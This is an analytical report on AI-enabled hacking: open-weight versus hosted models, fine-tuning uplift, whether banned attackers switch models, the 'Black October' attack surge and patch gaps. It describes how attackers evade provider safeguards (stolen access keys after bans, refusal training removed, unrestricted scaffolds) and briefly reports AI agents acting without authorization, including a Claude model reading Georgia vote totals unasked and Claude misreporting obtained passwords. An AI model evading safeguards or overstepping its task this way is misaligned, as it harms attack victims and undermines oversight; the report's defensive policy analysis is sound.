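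Selecting the code is difficult partly because nearly all code is sound. After a reader's challenge, Aisle showed its models the corrected version of the FreeBSD function. Six models examined it three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. Models probably make more mistakes on corrected code than on ordinary code, but flaws are so rare that even with a much lower error rate, most of a model's flags would be wrong, as with classifiers that look for malicious requests.

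*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a test without Aisle's hints, in which none of the models found either flaw. They mostly failed even when the researchers pointed out the right function. In a comment on the paper, Fort replied that critics were confusing Aisle's "toy experiments" with the performance of its real system.

That system does have a strong record. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that Aisle found 6 of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data. This is good evidence that experts could find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. It is much weaker evidence about small open-weight models, because Aisle has used many models, including Anthropic's, and a lot of human expertise.

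The difference between finding and recognizing flaws also matters for GLM-5.3's high CyberGym score, which was slightly above Mythos 5's. CyberGym uses known flaws, and noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that it measures something other than finding a vulnerability. When CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, 759 crashes led to only 9 confirmed ones. Like GLM-5.3's reliance on memorized code, this is a reason to doubt that its score would carry over to unfamiliar software.

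Knowing where a flaw is doesn't make the rest of an attack easy. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested how well four models could attack simulated networks, varying how much the models were told in advance. All four did much better when they knew which services to target and which known flaws those services had, but even then the best model failed on nearly half the networks.

Weaker models are therefore most useful to attackers against flaws that somebody has already located. A published fix largely reveals where the flaw is, which helps explain how GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks.

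### Two results on fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and the two best-known results seem to disagree about how much it can add to hacking ability.

In its August 2025 study of gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars. It then used its own best methods to train the model on 264 hacking exercises. On professional-level exercises, the trained version scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. On simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints, so those results can't be used to compare them.

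OpenAI tried other ways of improving the model, and none added more than four percentage points. It estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical on downloaded code, but hardly on a live network.

The original gpt-oss hadn't refused any of the hacking tests, so refusals couldn't explain the small gain. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Extra training on hacking did little to correct them. A reassuring result suited OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, but the company was open about the study's limits. The training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown flaws, and the scaffolding was simple.

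By contrast, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai built both models on the same base model and says that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning training after the initial run on huge amounts of text. Z.ai specifies the scaffold it used for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so some of the increase could come from different test conditions. Most of it is probably real, since Japan's AI Safety Institute tested both models and also found that the score had more than doubled.

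OpenAI's explanation helps reconcile the two results. OpenAI gave gpt-oss narrow practice in hacking, but the model's main problem was weak general competence at long tasks. Z.ai trained its model on a much broader range of work, including long software projects, and general competence rose sharply, with the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, going from 4.6% to 28.3%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws but didn't intend such a large improvement in building exploits. Z.ai also started with a much larger model, of 753 billion parameters against about 120 billion for gpt-oss.

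Neither case closely matches a criminal gang's situation. Z.ai is a major AI developer, and the attacker OpenAI imagined had OpenAI's own training methods. A gang probably couldn't have turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, but it didn't need to, because Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 within about three months of those of GLM-5.2. A government or large company might be able to do such training privately.

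### What a threshold on the bare model misses

Many proposals for controlling AI models require stronger safeguards, or keep a model closed, once it scores above a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 50% and a new model scores 40% in the developer's test. If an attacker can improve that score by 40%, as Wei and colleagues did, the model reaches 56%. The developer's measurement was correct, but the threshold should apply to the best score an attacker could get with the additions they can afford.

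Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) rates the risk of an open-weight coding model the company released as "moderate", based on tests that gave the model basic tools and ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge. Meta didn't test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a weak assumption for open weights, since one expert can modify a model and share the result with people who lack that skill. Meta also says that richer scaffolding might reveal more ability. The rating may well be right, because similar open-weight models did as well or better on the same tests, but that reasoning wouldn't work for a model well ahead of the others.

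Better testing would solve part of the problem. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores across a range of budgets, from what a poorly funded attacker could spend to what a government could. Such testing costs more than a standard test and makes results harder to compare over time. AISI limits its regular measurements to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep them comparable, and acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do.

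A test of GLM-5.2 at release could not have measured the effect of training that Z.ai did later. If the rule applied to every new release, a threshold of 40% on ExploitBench would have allowed GLM-5.2 in June and stopped GLM-5.3 in August, but it would not have caught a version that someone trained privately from the published weights of GLM-5.2. Regulators could lower the threshold to leave a margin for later improvements, but nobody knows how large to make it. A margin based on the gpt-oss study would be close to zero, while one based on GLM-5.3 would be 30 points.

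For a hosted model, the provider can repeat its tests as scaffolding improves and tighten the safeguards if necessary. The provider also often controls the scaffold, which *Cochise* calls the natural place to enforce safety limits because all of the model's actions pass through it. Someone who runs an open-weight model can use a scaffold without those limits. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to judge how much any later scaffolding and fine-tuning could add before publishing the weights.

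Measuring only marginal uplift doesn't avoid this problem. OpenAI warned in the gpt-oss study that a series of small steps could add up to dangerous open-weight models. If each developer's release tests also leave out what others will add later, open-weight models could become dangerous sooner than any of those tests would indicate.

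## Which models attackers use, and whether they switch when blocked

The third step of the replication argument is that blocked attackers will switch to an unguarded model and lose little by doing so. Open-weight models can now do much of the work, but attackers may find them harder to run or less reliable. Tests of models can't settle whether the third step is true, because it depends on what attackers do.

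### How switching reduces the value of a safeguard

Suppose a provider's safeguards block every attacker who tries to use its models. A share s of those attackers switch to another model and keep a share r of the uplift they would have had. The others give up on AI help. The safeguards then remove this share of the total uplift:

- share removed = 1 − s × r

If 60% switch and keep 80% of the benefit, safeguards remove 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%. If both figures are 95%, safeguards remove about 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has published a measurement of how many blocked attackers switch. Other values give:

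| | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | 92% | 84% | 81% |
| s = 0.6 | 76% | 52% | 43% |
| s = 0.95 | 62% | 24% | 10% |

The replication argument holds only if s and r are both close to 1. If most attackers switch but lose half the benefit, or keep all the benefit but rarely switch, safeguards still remove a lot of that benefit.

The value of r depends on the task. It is probably close to 1 for break-ins like those in Uren's account, since open-weight models can now do much of that work. It is much lower for taking over all of AISI's simulated network. Kimi K3 did this in 1 of 10 attempts, and the best hosted models did it in at least 6. If only a complete takeover counts, and the attacker couldn't manage one without AI, r is at most 0.17. Safeguards would then remove at least 83% of the uplift even if every blocked attacker switched.

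The formula treats all attackers alike, so it overstates the effect of safeguards if the most dangerous attackers are also the most likely to switch. In another invented example, 90 of 100 attackers are amateurs who each gain 1 unit of uplift, and half of them switch. The other 10 are professionals who each gain 20 units, and all of them switch. Everyone who switches keeps 80% of their uplift. Since 55% of the attackers switch, the formula gives a 56% reduction in uplift. But the amateurs keep 36 units and the professionals keep 160, out of an original 290, so safeguards remove only 32%.

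The formula also assumes that safeguards block every attacker. If they block only a share b of attackers, they remove b × (1 − s × r). The hosted models hardly ever refused the hacker in Uren's account, so b was close to zero in that case.

### What providers have caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the best-known case, a spying operation that used Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

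The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organizations. During the operation, Claude had sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that others could investigate. It also asked why Chinese attackers who wanted secrecy would use Claude when they had plenty of Chinese models. A plausible reason is that the open-weight models of that period were well behind the best hosted ones.

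Spies kept using Claude in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group that the company links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, and makers of drones or drone parts. It used Claude to pick targets, rework malware that security products had detected, and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

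The same report describes criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and broke into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

These cases are good evidence that some capable attackers prefer a hosted model even when they have strong reasons to hide. The Russian group sent an American company requests that exposed its targets and methods. But for most of the period, attackers had no open-weight model as good as GLM-5.2, which came out only in June 2026. The groups may also have used other models for work that Anthropic never saw.

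Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in this period. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The company credits the stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos, which is plausible, though Fable 5 had been public for only about two months by the end of August. The result also suggests that an attacker blocked by Fable could easily switch to an older Claude model without leaving Anthropic.

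A banned attacker can also come back through someone else's account. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from a victim and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. If attackers like these are banned, they only need to get another key, so they may have little reason to set up their own model.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users sought help with malware, and only 54 used Claude to move through a network after breaking in. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

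A study of what those 832 users did after their bans would test the third premise directly. Some probably opened new accounts, and others may have moved to other models or gone back to working without AI. Guru and colleagues studied only what the users did before the bans, and Anthropic has no obvious way to track them on another company's models.

Other providers' reports add little about switching. In July, the security researcher Saxe (2026) wrote in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that threat reports from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all indicated that AI had mostly improved existing tactics, especially reconnaissance and deceiving people into giving up access. This is evidence about how much AI helped attackers, but it doesn't show whether those who were blocked switched to other models.

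### Why the public record favors hosted models

Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine sends no requests to a provider, so no company has a log to search. Public reports would therefore mostly describe hosted models even if attackers used downloaded ones just as often.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 50 attackers use hosted models and 50 run models privately. Providers catch 40% of the first group, and researchers happen to find 4% of each group in some other way, such as by finding an attacker's server open to the internet. If no attacker is found twice, the public learns of 22 attackers with hosted models and 2 with private ones. Hosted models then account for 92% of known cases, even though only half of all the attackers use them.

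The attackers' own servers are better evidence, because a researcher can find one whatever model the attacker uses. Four such cases are public.

The first case is the hacker who broke into at least 14 companies. The hacker launched attacks from a stolen server, and its owner copied the files before cleaning it. Tiberium's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* quotes OALABS as saying that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, drove most of the attacks and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, only a few. The case did not come to light through either company's monitoring.

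Researchers also found an exposed server belonging to Bissa scanner, an operation active since at least September 2025. The operation had collected more than 900 successful exploits with help from Claude Code, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*.

Claude Code is scaffolding that can run other companies' models, so its use in an attack doesn't always mean that a Claude model was involved. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes an open directory that the security company Hunt.io found in June 2026, which held the working files of an operation against government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan. Claude Code ran commands and kept the sessions going, while the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro did the reasoning and wrote the scripts. The attackers stole a database of Thai government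 employees and gained access to complaints that Afghan citizens had sent to their government. They had also scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries.

In October, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen exposed control panels for malicious uses of Cairn, a free program that coordinates several AI agents. Fagerland used the panels to watch one Chinese-speaking hacker's agents try to break into more than 1,200 websites. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours.

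Fagerland estimated that the campaign cost roughly $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. According to press reports, the hacker used a mix of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* that the researchers had no bills to confirm the cost. They inferred from the names of the hacker's workflows that the model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working with Claude Code. If the setup was like the one Hunt.io found, DeepSeek's model did the reasoning in this campaign too.

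One of the four servers held clear evidence of hosted models, one held only the name of the tool, and two held evidence pointing to DeepSeek. Four cases are far too few to estimate a share, but they suggest that DeepSeek is much more common among attackers than Anthropic's reports could show. The four cases probably undercount private use, since an attacker careful enough to run a model privately is also less likely to leave a server open.

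The two DeepSeek cases are weak evidence of switching, however, because neither shows that the attackers had first tried a Claude model and been refused. They may have chosen DeepSeek because it is much cheaper. The cases also don't show that the attackers ran the model on their own machines. If they rented it, the company that hosted it may have had logs of the whole operation.

Other reports name the scaffolding, which is the software that directs a model, but not the model itself. The security firm Gambit found in August that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, to break into seven organizations. In September it described agent-driven attacks that hit at least 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 payment card records. Antipov lists three agent programs used in those attacks, all of them scaffolding. Such reports help defenders recognize an attack,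 but readers can't tell from them whether a model provider had a chance to stop it.

### Would attackers rather work unobserved?

Uren and Saxe both think that unmonitored models will suit attackers better. Saxe makes the fuller argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written shortly after GLM-5.2 was released. Saxe argues that the main drawback of a hosted model for attackers was its logs. Even an attacker who got past the refusals left a record of targets and methods that defenders could read later. Saxe thinks this drawback helped limit attackers' use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 removed it, because the model can run privately on eight high-end chips. Saxe also considers its refusals trivial to train away.

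In Saxe's account, attackers held back for months because hosted models kept logs, and they changed their behavior only once they had an unmonitored model of similar quality. If this is right, it supports the replication argument for the second half of 2026, but it also means that monitoring hosted models was a useful safeguard before then.

Saxe went further in July, writing that attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because dedicated teams would monitor and block them. This is hard to reconcile with the 832 banned accounts, or with the two state-linked groups that ran much of their work through Claude. Many other attackers may have stayed away from closed models, as Saxe expected. We can't rule this out, because the evidence mainly covers attackers who were caught, but for the same reason there is little direct evidence for it.

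Attackers have practical reasons to stay with a hosted model. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who says that open models are less expensive but may be harder to set up. A reader of Saxe's June post was surprised that malicious users hadn't taken up DeepSeek's models more widely, and suggested that this was because the biggest models are difficult to run and renting one from another company brings back the risk of monitoring.

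A lack of skill may also hold attackers back. Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2 within days of its release. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who described those discussions, also said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen wasn't very good. He thought that criminals overall had more desire than skill to use AI at large scale.

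A black market could remove much of this difficulty. Criminals already sell each other malicious chatbots and stolen access keys, and Saxe expects some to start renting out near-frontier open-weight models. Customers would need no hardware and little expertise. They would have to trust a criminal with their targets and methods, but people who buy stolen passwords already take that kind of risk. If such services become common and reliable, s will rise most among amateurs, who now have the most trouble switching.

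Attackers who judged a private model to be just as good overall could have left hosted models before being blocked. Those who remain presumably find hosted models better or easier to use, so they stand to lose more than the average attacker when a safeguard stops them. This makes r lower for the people a safeguard affects than for attackers in general. Habit has the opposite effect, since some attackers may never have tried an open-weight model and might find it better than they expected when a ban forces them to use one.

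The third premise therefore seems most plausible for professional criminals doing routine break-ins, who can afford the hardware and for whom open-weight models are good enough. It is less plausible for attackers who need the newest abilities, and for amateurs, at least until someone sells them an easy-to-use service.

### Black October

Saxe wrote in July that "the sky is not falling", because attackers had adopted AI without causing the crisis that supporters of restrictions seemed to expect. But in October 2026, most of the 16 incident response, technology and insurance companies that Reuters surveyed reported dramatic increases in break-ins. Many put the rise at 30% to 100%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). On October 29 alone, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January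 to June. The same day, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

The percentages can't be averaged, because some companies compared October 2026 with October 2025 and others compared it with the rest of 2026. Security companies also benefit from alarm about hacking. But turning away paying customers is expensive, so Sygnia's account is good evidence that demand exceeded what it could handle.

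Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, includes under the label "Black October" attacks by criminals, AI agents that acted without authorization, and incidents caused by human error. In one case, a Claude model that Anthropic was using for a statistics project read public vote totals from the state of Georgia without being asked. A count of Black October incidents would therefore overstate criminals' use of AI.

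The most widespread danger came from two flaws that researchers had found, with the help of AI, in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Some European governments took websites offline on October 21. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that day that it had seen no attacks using the flaws, but by October 26 it had listed them as under active attack and given federal civilian agencies three days to fix them. Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026) reports that attackers moved to exploit the flaws within hours.

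Once the researchers had disclosed the flaws, attackers no longer needed a model that could find them. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could already turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so an open-weight model might well have been able to write the PHP exploit too. There is no public evidence that anyone used one for this, and a skilled person could have written the exploit without AI.

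Published accounts don't link the surge as a whole to any particular model. Experts cited in the Reuters survey blame freely available agentic tools, a kind of scaffolding. Lake links one major case to ARTEX, another agentic tool. OpenCode, a coding platform, lost control of some users' accounts during what its founder called 48 hours of nonstop attack by an autonomous AI model, which Forlini doesn't identify. On December 1, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, confirmed an intrusion into federal networks that had apparently involved AI tools, but he didn't name any. The campaign that Fagerland watched is the closest to an exception, but the evidence that it used DeepSeek is the name of a workflow.

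The surge came four months after GLM-5.2 and two months after GLM-5.3, which fits Saxe's warning in June. The timing would fit equally well if attackers had built better scaffolding around hosted models, or if the PHP flaws had set off much of the surge. Victims usually can't tell which of these happened. They can see what an intruder did on their network, but the evidence of which model the intruder used is in a provider's logs or on the attacker's own machine.

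## What defenders gain from a delay of some months

Even if open-weight models catch up and blocked attackers switch to them, the replication argument can fail, because harm also depends on when attackers get the help. A safeguard may only need to last until defenders have found the flaws that a new model could exploit, written fixes and installed them.

### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer starts when the first models gain a dangerous ability and ends when anyone can get a model with that ability. During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

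Toner argues that although the best model costs more to train each year, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so a government that wanted to keep that ability from everyone forever would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land. She concludes that permanent restrictions would be invasive and wouldn't work, but that a short delay is worth having.

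A year earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had distinguished how widely an AI capability spreads from how much harm it does at a given level of spread. They called for more work on reducing the harm, because controlling the spread gets harder as more developers build advanced models. Toner's buffer connects the two, since slowing the spread gives people time to reduce the harm.

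Toner thinks a buffer can be lengthened if developers delay the spread of an ability, or if forecasters predict it sooner so that defenders start earlier. Much of the work she recommends for defenders, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning for recovery after a major attack, needs no AI. She also warns that a buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

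### How patching speed changes the value of a lead

Suppose that defenders know about a set of flaws when the lead begins, and that they fix half of the remaining ones every h days. After t days, the share still open is:

- share open = 2^(−t/h)

Defenders who fix half of their remaining vulnerabilities every 60 days still have 12.5% open after a lead of 180 days, while those who need 240 days to fix half still have about 59% open. The table adds a very fast and a very slow group, and shows how much each group gains from the last 60 days of the lead. All the rates are illustrative.

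| Days to fix half of what remains | Open after 120 days | Open after 180 days | Gain from the last 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.4 points |
| 60 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5 points |
| 240 | 71% | 59% | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

The extra two months mostly help defenders of middling speed, because the fastest hardly need the time and the slowest can do little with it.

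Only the ratio of t to h matters, so fixing flaws twice as fast does as much good as doubling the lead. At 240 days per halving, defenders would need a lead of 720 days to reach 12.5%, far more than the four to seven months that AISI measured. The lead depends largely on rival developers, but defenders have some control over how fast they fix flaws.

The formula is too favorable to defenders because it assumes that they know every flaw from the first day, that no attacker can use one before the lead ends, and that a flaw stops mattering as soon as someone writes a fix.

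### What Project Glasswing found, and how much of it got fixed

If GLM-5.3 counts as comparable to Mythos Preview, the lead lasted a little over 140 days, from April 7 until Z.ai published the weights around the end of August. Under the formula, about 19% of flaws would still be open at the end of that period if the number of open flaws halves every 60 days, and 66% if it halves every 240 days.

By May 22, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less serious ones. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, but said it would publish more once the fixes were widely installed.

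Anthropic scanned open-source software itself. Maintainers had fixed 75, or 14%, of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes, but it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

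The security expert Bruce Schneier was unimpressed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, noting that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. He is right that outsiders can't verify the 10,000, though Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since the details would help attackers.

Anthropic also keeps a running count of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, at all levels of severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May on a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on November 2:

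| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

On May 22, open-source maintainers had 1,499 reported flaws still to fix. Over the next 164 days they fixed 532, counting both old and new reports. Even if all those fixes had gone to the older reports, 65% of the older reports would still be open. At that rate, the number still open would halve about every 260 days. By this rough estimate, open-source maintainers look much more like the slow defenders in the example than the fast ones.

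The real speed could be lower, because some of the fixes must have gone to newer reports. It could also be higher, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every fix, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an outside check may describe flaws that aren't real.

Finding more flaws would not have helped much. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reports that came through this review had gone to maintainers. Anthropic says human review limits how many it can report. Paying for more reviewers and maintainers might have done more for open-source users than another month's head start.

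Companies that own their code can repair it faster. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security product, customers used Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7 was publicly available, so these repairs didn't depend on keeping Mythos Preview restricted.

The lead was also never complete. The security company VulnCheck found several flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers seemed to have fixed before Anthropic reported them. It compared these to an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. If other researchers can find the same flaws, some attackers probably can too.

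### Firefox as a favorable case

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got more out of early access than most open-source projects could. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. In all of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A volunteer who maintains a small library alone can't do anything similar.

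The 271 fixes don't amount to 271 prevented attacks. Firefox has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to combine flaws, and Mozilla generally doesn't check whether a particular flaw would be usable in practice. Mozilla also found that Mythos Preview had repeatedly tried one route of attack that an earlier design change had closed. Changes like that protect users even from flaws nobody has found yet, and Mozilla had made this one without help from Mythos Preview.

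It is hard to say how much of Mozilla's success came from having a restricted model. Earlier work with the public model Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, about a twelfth as many. But Mozilla credits both better scaffolding and better models, and it had built much of that scaffolding with public models before it got Mythos Preview.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is optimistic about the long run. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work on a single flaw, while defenders had to find them all. If models can find any flaw that a human expert can, defenders can find them without months of expert work, and since "the defects are finite", they can eventually remove them. Mozilla says it has seen no kind of flaw that an expert could find and Mythos Preview couldn't. On this view, a lead gives defenders time to clear the backlog of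 existing flaws, which should leave much less for later models to find.

In November, however, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported. The backlog may still be shrinking, and some of the flaws may have been in code written since April. But even one of the best-resourced open-source projects hadn't cleared its backlog in half a year, and a stronger model can restart the race between attackers and defenders to find flaws. Mozilla also sees a risk that AI-written code will become too complicated for people to understand, which could add flaws as fast as models find them.

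### Fixes that reveal the flaw

A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, which gives attackers an opportunity until the fix reaches users. Security specialists call this period the patch gap. Attackers have long exploited it, but the work used to be slow. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

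*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much faster this work had become. The researchers gave Anthropic's models 18 Firefox fixes and 21 fixes to the core of Windows. One of them, Mythos Preview, built working exploits for 8 flaws in each set. Its first Firefox exploit took under an hour, while Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release a fix after it became public. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. The Firefox tests used one component of the browser on its own, so a real attack would have to get through more protections.

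The public model Opus 4.8 built two Firefox exploits and none for Windows, even with its safeguards off. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore still kept much of the ability to build such exploits from attackers in June.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 tried to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits against the complete browser. The model had up to 48 hours for each version and could use only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, and the fastest attack took 12 hours. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements to make them less conspicuous. GLM-5.3 recognized them anyway, and no provider's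 safeguards stopped the work.

The figure of about $1,000 per attack excludes startup costs. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second, undisclosed flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

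Epoch also spent around $100,000 on having GLM-5.3 try to break into Google's Chrome browser, and it never succeeded. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a stronger open-weight model or better instructions might have worked. Still, an attacker with the same model and a similar budget would have got into one browser and not the other, so the software's defenses matter.

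Both studies suggest that a lead can backfire for people who update slowly, since publishing a fix can expose them to a flaw that nobody knew about before. Suppose a project publishes 400 fixes a month, roughly Mozilla's rate in April, and each takes 19 days to reach users. On an average day, about 250 fixes are public but not yet available to users. If each takes 5 days, the number falls to 67. (Only some of these would lead to a usable attack.)

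The main advice to software makers is therefore to shorten the gap. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them more quickly from test versions to the main release. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which is an improvement on a monthly schedule, but an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit could still have most of a week to use it.

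Xiao and colleagues also advise organizations to install updates sooner. Their results are a reason not to rely too heavily on existing ratings when deciding what to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and turned one into a full exploit. In the longer run, Xiao and colleagues want software makers to move critical components to programming languages that rule out common kinds of flaw, leaving fewer flaws to fix.

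### Late warnings and equipment that nobody updates

Most organizations weren't Glasswing partners and learned about the danger from public warnings. On June 23, Fadilpašić (2026) reported one such warning in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI models specialized for cyberattacks were only months away and called for a response from the whole of society.

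A warning of this kind is Toner's second way of lengthening the buffer. This one proved accurate when Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about two months later. But an organization that began preparing on the day of the warning had around 66 days, less than half the time the first Glasswing partners had. Even if it could fix half its remaining flaws every 60 days, 47% would still have been open when the weights came out. Many organizations would have spent much of that time finding staff and money. Earlier public warnings might have helped them more than a longer restriction on Mythos Preview.

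Some equipment gets updates rarely or never. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances. Some of these must run without interruption, and some depend on a manufacturer for every update. For a device that will never get a fix, h is infinite and the share of flaws left open stays at 100%, however long the lead lasts.

Owners of such equipment can still use the time to replace it, disconnect it from the internet or restrict who can reach it. Anthropic likewise recommends measures that don't depend on any single fix, such as safer default settings, more than one login check, and detailed logs. These take planning and money, and the delay helps only owners who use it to act.

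### Would an open Mythos in April have been fine?

The value of the lead depends on what would have happened without it. In April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos.

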